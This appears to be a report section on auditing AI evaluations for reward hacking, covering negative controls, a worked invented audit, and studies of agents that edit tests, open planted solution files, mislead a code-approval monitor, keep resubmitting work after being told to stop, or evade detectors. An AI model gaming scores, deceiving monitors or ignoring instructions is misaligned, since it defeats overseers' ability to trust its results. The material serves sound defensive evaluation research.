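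A team that doesn't know its groups in advance can search for them in one part of the data and test them in another. *SubROC* (2025) does this, and compares each group it finds with 1,000 random sets of examples of the same size and class balance. These sets are a negative control for the grouping because they are chosen without regard to the feature the group's members share. If many of them have scores as unusual as the group's, the feature probably doesn't matter.

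A difference that passes these tests is still likely to be smaller than it looks, because the team selected it for being large. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* recommends confirming its size on new data.

A team that suspects reward hacking can often check by reading the file. Establishing that a Codex program contained 41 verse ids, for example, did not require a p-value. A suspicious slice of the results found after the fact is weak evidence by itself, but it is a good reason to read those answers first.

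### Hacks that affect every example

A breakdown can expose a hack only if the hack works better on some examples than on others. For example, a scorer might have a loophole that gives credit for one in four wrong answers, whatever the topic. If a test has 1,000 questions in ten files and a system answers 60% of each file correctly, it will score 70% on every file. The gain stays at ten points whichever file is left out and however the files are weighted, and the paired comparison shows 100 questions gained and none lost, which a real improvement would rarely match.

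If the files differed in difficulty, the loophole would add 20 points to a file with a true score of 20% and only five to a file with a true score of 80%. But real improvements are often larger on harder files too, because there is more room to improve.

When METR tested o3 on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, the model eventually hacked the reward in every attempt at one task, so there were no clean attempts to compare with. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, another set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench overall, possibly because the model could see the whole scoring function there.

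METR found some of the RE-Bench cases by looking for unusually high scores. When its staff read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found hacking, they discovered many more attempts, most of which the scores could not have revealed because the hacks had failed. Looking for high scores did not work on HCAST, where many tasks are pass or fail and no score can exceed 1, so a successful hack looks like any other pass. There METR had another model read the records of the runs.

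## How evaluators combine controls with other checks

As of late 2026, negative controls are not a standard part of AI evaluation. Evaluators mostly try to close loopholes before a test and then search the records of each run for cheating. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, guidance from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends both. It suggests limiting internet access, stating the rules in the prompt, protecting the files the scorer uses and adding tests that agents cannot see. It also recommends having AI models review transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. It does not list runs with shuffled labels or a disabled mechanism. One likely reason is that CAISI measures how well finished models perform, while those two controls test an explanation for why a score rose.

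Controls that take less work are more common in new benchmarks. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build benchmarks, and their program first submitted the agent's own reference solution to each one. If the solution scored below 0.9, the agent had to repair the benchmark before any model attempted it. The researchers also tested models that had played no part in building the benchmarks, in case the agent had merely found questions that its usual test models got wrong.

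Some evaluators run a control without calling it one. According to NIST, Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Comparing performance with and without the block is a closed-shortcut comparison, although the block may also have cut off some legitimate help.

Comparing scores across benchmarks can serve a similar purpose. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a Poolside model whose score on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, rose by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. The team suspected a hack because the model's other benchmark scores had not risen in the same way, and soon found that the test environments still contained each project's version history, which can include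 later fixes.

### A worked audit

Suppose the team in the invented case trains its model on solved problems and also lets it look up similar ones while it answers. The model's score on 1,000 questions rises from 60% to 70%, and the team credits the lookup. The team trained only one version, so it did not pick the luckiest of several. A test run costs $20, a training run $2,000, and a new question $10 to write and check. The table lists the checks in order of cost.

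| Check | Cost | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null agent | Almost nothing | Blank answers score 4% | Fix the scorer and mark the saved answers again, which gives 60% and 68% |
| Correct answers | Almost nothing | The answer key scores 98% | Fix the scorer again, which gives 61% and 69% |
| Breakdown | Almost nothing | One file of 50 questions goes from 20 right answers to 50 | Drop that file, which leaves 62.1% and 67.4% |
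| Disabled mechanism | $20 | The system scores 66.3% when the lookup returns neutral text | Stop crediting the lookup |
| Shuffled labels, three runs | $6,060 | 61.7%, 62.3% and 62.6% | Credit the training on correct answers |
| Held-out set of 1,000 new questions | $10,040 | 60.1% for the old model and 63.1% for the new one | Report a gain of about three points |

Blank answers score 4% because, on 40 questions, the scorer checks whether the submitted answer appears in a longer reference text, and a blank always matches. The new system left 20 of those questions blank, so it has 20 fewer answers marked correct once the fault is fixed. The answer key scores below 100% because the scorer rejects numbers written with a comma. Fixing that gives each system ten more correct answers, so the gain stays at eight points.

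A rise from 20 to 50 in one file is far too large to be chance. The team reads the file and finds that all 50 questions, with their answers, are among the solved problems the system can look up. On the other 950 questions, 95 answers improved and 45 got worse, a net gain of 5.3 points (95% interval 2.8 to 7.7).

When neutral text replaces the solutions, the system gets only ten fewer answers right. If the real lookup corrects 45 answers and spoils 35, the interval for its contribution runs from −0.8 to 2.9 points. The lookup may help a little, but most of the gain comes from something else. The team keeps the neutral text from here on and tests a new claim, that training on solved problems raises the score from 62.1% to 66.3%.

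The three shuffled runs score close to the 62.1% baseline, so the gain depends on correct answers. On the new questions, 80 answers improve and 50 get worse. The three-point gain has an interval of 0.8 to 5.2 points.

Besides limiting cost, this order lets the team find the scorer's faults before using it to mark every later run. The held-out set comes last because the team can use it only once before it starts to become validation data. If the gain had vanished at an earlier step, the team could have stopped there and saved the remaining money.

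### The cost of shuffled runs

If a training run costs *T*, a test run costs *E*, and the team trains *k* versions before choosing one, then *B* shuffles cost

*B* × *k* × (*T* + *E*).

The team needs at least 19 shuffles to get a p-value of 0.05, which would cost $38,380 for a single version at the invented prices. For a p-value of 0.01, it needs at least 99 shuffles, at about $200,000. If the team had picked the best of 20 versions, those 99 shuffles would cost about $4 million.

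The audit used three shuffles, so its p-value could not fall below 0.25. The shuffles still give a rough estimate of how much of the gain remains without correct labels, which is often what the team most needs to know.

The team can also stop early. If it plans 19 shuffles and one matches the real score, the p-value will be at least 0.1 regardless of the other results. Stopping early saves money only when the claim is failing.

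Another option is to run the control on a smaller model or with less training. The team then also needs a positive control, which is a run with correct labels in the same reduced setup. If correct labels don't improve performance there, the lack of improvement with shuffled labels is uninformative.

If the team mainly doubts the scorer, it can shuffle the saved answers among the questions and score them again, which requires no training. A scorer that accepts anything in the right format will still give a high score.

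If the main worry is luck, measuring the noise directly may be enough. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 tune the training of programs that steer spacecraft. The model searched freely, but the researchers credited a result only after it passed a separate audit. The audit involved measuring how much scores varied between seeds, retraining the best version with new seeds, and undoing the model's edits one at a time to see which mattered.

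Jain and Linares used a random search over the same settings as a control for the model's judgement. On a docking task, the random search found no program that met the safety requirement, while the audited program stayed out of the forbidden zone with every seed. They also hid the target and the baseline score from the model so that it could not simply recall a good configuration. However, testing with new seeds would not expose a leak, because leaked answers help whatever the seed.

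### Checks on behaviour

All the controls in the audit compare scores. An agent that writes programs or runs commands also leaves evidence of how it got its score, and evaluators can search that evidence for cheating.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared three ways of detecting reward hacking on 154 hard programming problems. The agents could read and edit the tests for their own programs. The researchers hid up to ten other tests per problem, checked for changes to the test files and asked language models to judge the finished programs. People then reviewed the suspicious cases.

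The hidden tests produced both false positives and false negatives. On the 145 problems with sound tests, three commercial agents wrote nine programs that passed every visible test and failed a hidden one. Four of the nine were honest attempts with a small flaw. The hidden tests were no more thorough than the visible ones, so they also missed three programs by Claude Code that relied on a rule of thumb instead of solving the problem.

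The language models did better on the same problems. GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no cases, and two other models made no mistakes. But the comparison included only 12 confirmed cases, too few to rank the best judges. People also reviewed few of the programs that no method had flagged, so the true number of misses may be higher.

Changes to the test files did not reliably show whether a score was deserved. Google's Gemini CLI deleted a test file six times, and its program was correct every time. Gabor and colleagues think the tool learned in training to clean up after itself.

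Reviewing a whole transcript is harder than judging a finished program. CAISI starts with reviewer models that flag too much, has people check the flags, and then refines the instructions. It combines the verdicts of several models and treats their disagreements as a sign that a rule is unclear. Reviewers had been mistaking valid solutions for cheating, so they became much more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution, though its guidance gives no error rates.

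METR built a dataset, MALT, to measure such error rates. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models, of which people have checked 2,690. The checked transcripts include 1,014 honest runs, which act as negative controls for a reviewer, since any flag on them is a false alarm. Given a random transcript with reward hacking and a random honest one, the best reviewer ranked the hack more suspicious 96% of the time. When METR set the threshold so that reviewers flagged 5% of honest runs, the best reviewers caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs.

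Even that accuracy produces many false alarms when cheating is rare. If ten runs in 1,000 contain a hack, the reviewer will flag eight or nine of them along with about 50 honest runs, so only about one flag in seven is right. That share falls as models cheat less, and *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR also warns that MALT has few natural examples of bad behaviour and that many of the prompted ones are obvious.

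Evaluators can avoid some of this guesswork by recording which files an agent opens and changes. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) did this in *RewardHackingAgents* for agents that train models, and compared each reported score with one from an untouched copy of the scoring program. Two kinds of agent, told only to improve the score, tried to edit the scoring program in half of their runs. Atinafu and Cohen counted any such edit as attempted tampering, whatever its purpose. Using the untouched copy for the official score made the edits useless, but increased the typical running time by 25% to 31%.

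As a control, the evaluators ran an agent that changed nothing, and none of its 960 runs set off a false alarm. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that edits nothing cannot set off an alarm for editing the scorer. An agent that made many legitimate edits would have been a better control.

Records from the computer that runs the test can also settle cases that a transcript leaves unclear. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to work out which entries in a telecoms dataset belonged together. One agent worked from the data and another downloaded the answers, and both got full marks. Zheng and colleagues tested whether detectors could distinguish runs that used a loophole from runs that only had one available. A detector that used the computer's records was right 96% of the time, compared with 36% for one that saw only transcripts.

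Evaluators can also plant a shortcut and record which models use it. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) gave each of 89 tasks a folder containing the solution and the tests, and logged every access to those files. Their 2,225 runs cost about $2,500. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs with no warning, in 15.9% with a general warning against hacks, and never when told to stay away from solutions and tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often with the general warning (59.8%) than without it (47.7%).

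The log reliably shows whether a model opened a file, but opening a file is not always cheating. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task. The log also misses every shortcut that the researchers did not plant, and the result does not predict how a model will treat other shortcuts. Of the four models that Roth and colleagues also ran on ImpossibleBench, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the planted shortcuts and least often on ImpossibleBench.

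Meta's HackBench, from the same study as the benchmark-building agent, tests whether reviewers can identify the exact commands that make up a hack. Its 169 transcripts come from agents doing machine-learning research. A typical transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, of which one is a hack. Li and colleagues found natural hacks in 41 of the transcripts and had a model insert hacks into the other 128, so that they would know exactly where those hacks were.

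They measured performance with *F*₁, which combines precision (the share of flagged commands that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that the reviewer flags):

*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best model on HackBench, Claude Opus 5, averaged 64.88 out of 100. A reviewer that always flagged the one bad command and one innocent command would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and would score about 67. Claude Opus 5 may therefore have noticed most hacks but located them imprecisely, or it may have missed many of them altogether. Every transcript in HackBench contains a hack, so it cannot measure how often a reviewer would accuse an honest agent. Evaluators need honest runs, like those in MALT, to measure that.

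The table shows how these checks and the controls can make up for each other's gaps.

| Check | What it adds to controls | What controls add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | They find individual programs that fit only the visible tests | A trivial program that always returns 0 can show that the hidden tests are too weak |
| Transcript review | It can show how an agent cheated, including attempts that failed | They can reveal an undeserved gain that leaves no trace in the transcript, such as memorised answers |
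| File-access logs | They show which run used a loophole | They can reveal a leak through a route that nobody logs |
| Planted shortcuts | They show how often a model takes a known shortcut | Repeating the task without the shortcut shows how many points it was worth |

### Controls for the detectors

A detector's score can mislead like any other score. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on programming transcripts from Qwen3-8B, a small model whose prompts had encouraged it to take shortcuts. Some detectors learned from labels that marked every attempt to cheat, and others from labels that marked only successful attempts. An attempt fails if, for example, the model deletes a test that its program fails, but the program then fails another test.

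Jiang and colleagues then measured how often each detector ranked a run with an attempted shortcut above a run without one, where guessing would score 0.5. On problems where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained on attempts scored between 0.962 and 0.998. Those trained on successful hacks scored between 0.133 and 0.650, and most did worse than guessing. They had probably learned in part to recognise runs that passed, and so ranked honest successes above failed attempts to cheat. The difference was much smaller when the model could not edit the tests.

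The study includes two useful controls for this kind of error. Its main measure compares only runs on the same problem, because a detector could otherwise do well by learning the problems where cheating is more likely. For the problems with read-only tests, the researchers also checked one of their detectors on passing runs alone, where knowing that a run passed is no help, and the detector scored 0.993.

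A detector that works well in one setting can fail in another. One detector scored 0.987 on the study's own test problems but 0.634 in a different programming environment. The score of a simpler detector, based on the words in the code, fell from 0.96 to 0.14 when Jiang and colleagues penalised a model for whatever the detector flagged, because the model learned to write shortcuts with few comments.

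The wording of a task can also change the measured rate of hacking. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to show its "ability" to play chess. The model secretly used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition of ability that required the model's own reasoning, it used the program in none of five attempts. The definition may have cleared up a misunderstanding or led the model to suspect that someone was checking. Either way, evaluators who report a hacking rate should repeat the test with the rule stated explicitly.

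### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) combined several of these checks. In this Anthropic study, agents looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour.

Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, its data and its reasons for trying them. The system then froze the paper and later published it with the result, so the agent could not invent a new explanation afterwards.

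A monitor running Claude Opus 4.8 then read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. Another monitor checked that the code did what the paper described. The evaluator scored only the exact code that had been approved.

The evaluator was a separate program. It gave the agents a result for each benchmark and the geometric mean of those results, but never showed them the test examples. The operating system blocked access to the hidden benchmark, which the agents' instructions did not mention.

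The researchers used the hidden benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to test further, so it became validation data for those methods. For the final test, they used simulated conversations that they had not used to make that choice, a precaution many evaluations skip.

After the runs, another monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 transcripts, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged method. In ten cases the agent had built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. No attempt of either kind produced a method in the top three. The monitors may have missed other cases, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

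None of these safeguards involves repeating a successful method without its supposed cause. For many methods, doing so would take little computing. Of the methods for reducing power-seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one answer over another. For a shuffled-label control, evaluators could choose the preferred answer in each pair at random. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, so 99 shuffles would take about 50 hours.

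That control would test a single method, but the agents had picked the best of roughly 150. To account for this choice, evaluators would have to repeat the whole search for each shuffle. A full search used five agents for up to 48 hours at about $4 an hour each, or $960 in total, plus about 75 hours of training. Nineteen searches would cost about $18,000 for the agents and take more than 1,400 hours of training.

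### Who should run the controls

An agent can usefully run controls on its own results while it works, since it knows the code and may catch a leak or a bug before anyone else spends time on them. Other people should give those controls less weight, because an agent that gains from a high score on the real run also gains from a low score on the control.

A shuffled-label run that crashes or stops too early looks the same as one that ran properly and scored low. Reviewers should therefore check that the control ran properly, for instance by confirming that the model's training score rose as it memorised the shuffled labels.

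A post on the forum LessWrong, *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, describes agents that misbehaved when language models graded their work. The agents submitted identical work repeatedly to get a higher grade by luck, and continued after the researchers told them to stop.

Agents can learn reward hacking from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' earlier submissions. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. On a new problem with no earlier submissions to read, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

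Vaid studied agents that do tasks rather than agents that audit, but the results are a good reason to keep the two jobs separate. An auditing agent should start without the record shared by the agents it is checking. Evaluators should also remove rejected cheats from that record, since other agents may copy them.

An outside auditor may be another program, model or team. It needs at least its own copy of the scorer, a held-out set that the original agent has never seen, and the freedom to choose the seeds and shuffles after the agent has frozen its method. A different model is preferable to a second copy of the agent's model, which is likely to miss the same problems.

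A commenter on *automated alignment runs are hard to study* suggests having the research agent submit written instructions, which a separate agent would carry out. Evaluators would score only the second agent's work. Tricks missing from the instructions would then no longer contribute to the score, and a person could read the instructions to look for any tricks they contained.

The main cost of an outside audit is often people's time. A typical HackBench transcript is about as long as 180,000 words of prose. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take 12 hours and cost about $1,800 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers. People can skim much of a transcript because it is computer output, but nobody could read 1,601 transcripts closely. A practical compromise is to have models read every transcript and people read the flagged ones, plus a random sample of the rest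 to estimate how many hacks the models miss.

Outside auditors also need access to models and data that a company may want to keep secret. CAISI suggests that evaluators share transcripts from a representative subset of tasks, so that outsiders can look for cheating while the other tasks stay private. Outsiders can't rerun a control from transcripts, so they would still depend on the company for the runs with shuffled labels or disabled mechanisms.

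The expense is easiest to justify for results that people will rely on. In the worked audit, the team's own agent could run the first four checks on every new method for about $20 per method. The team could then pay an outsider about $16,000 to do the shuffled runs and the held-out test on only the method it plans to use.
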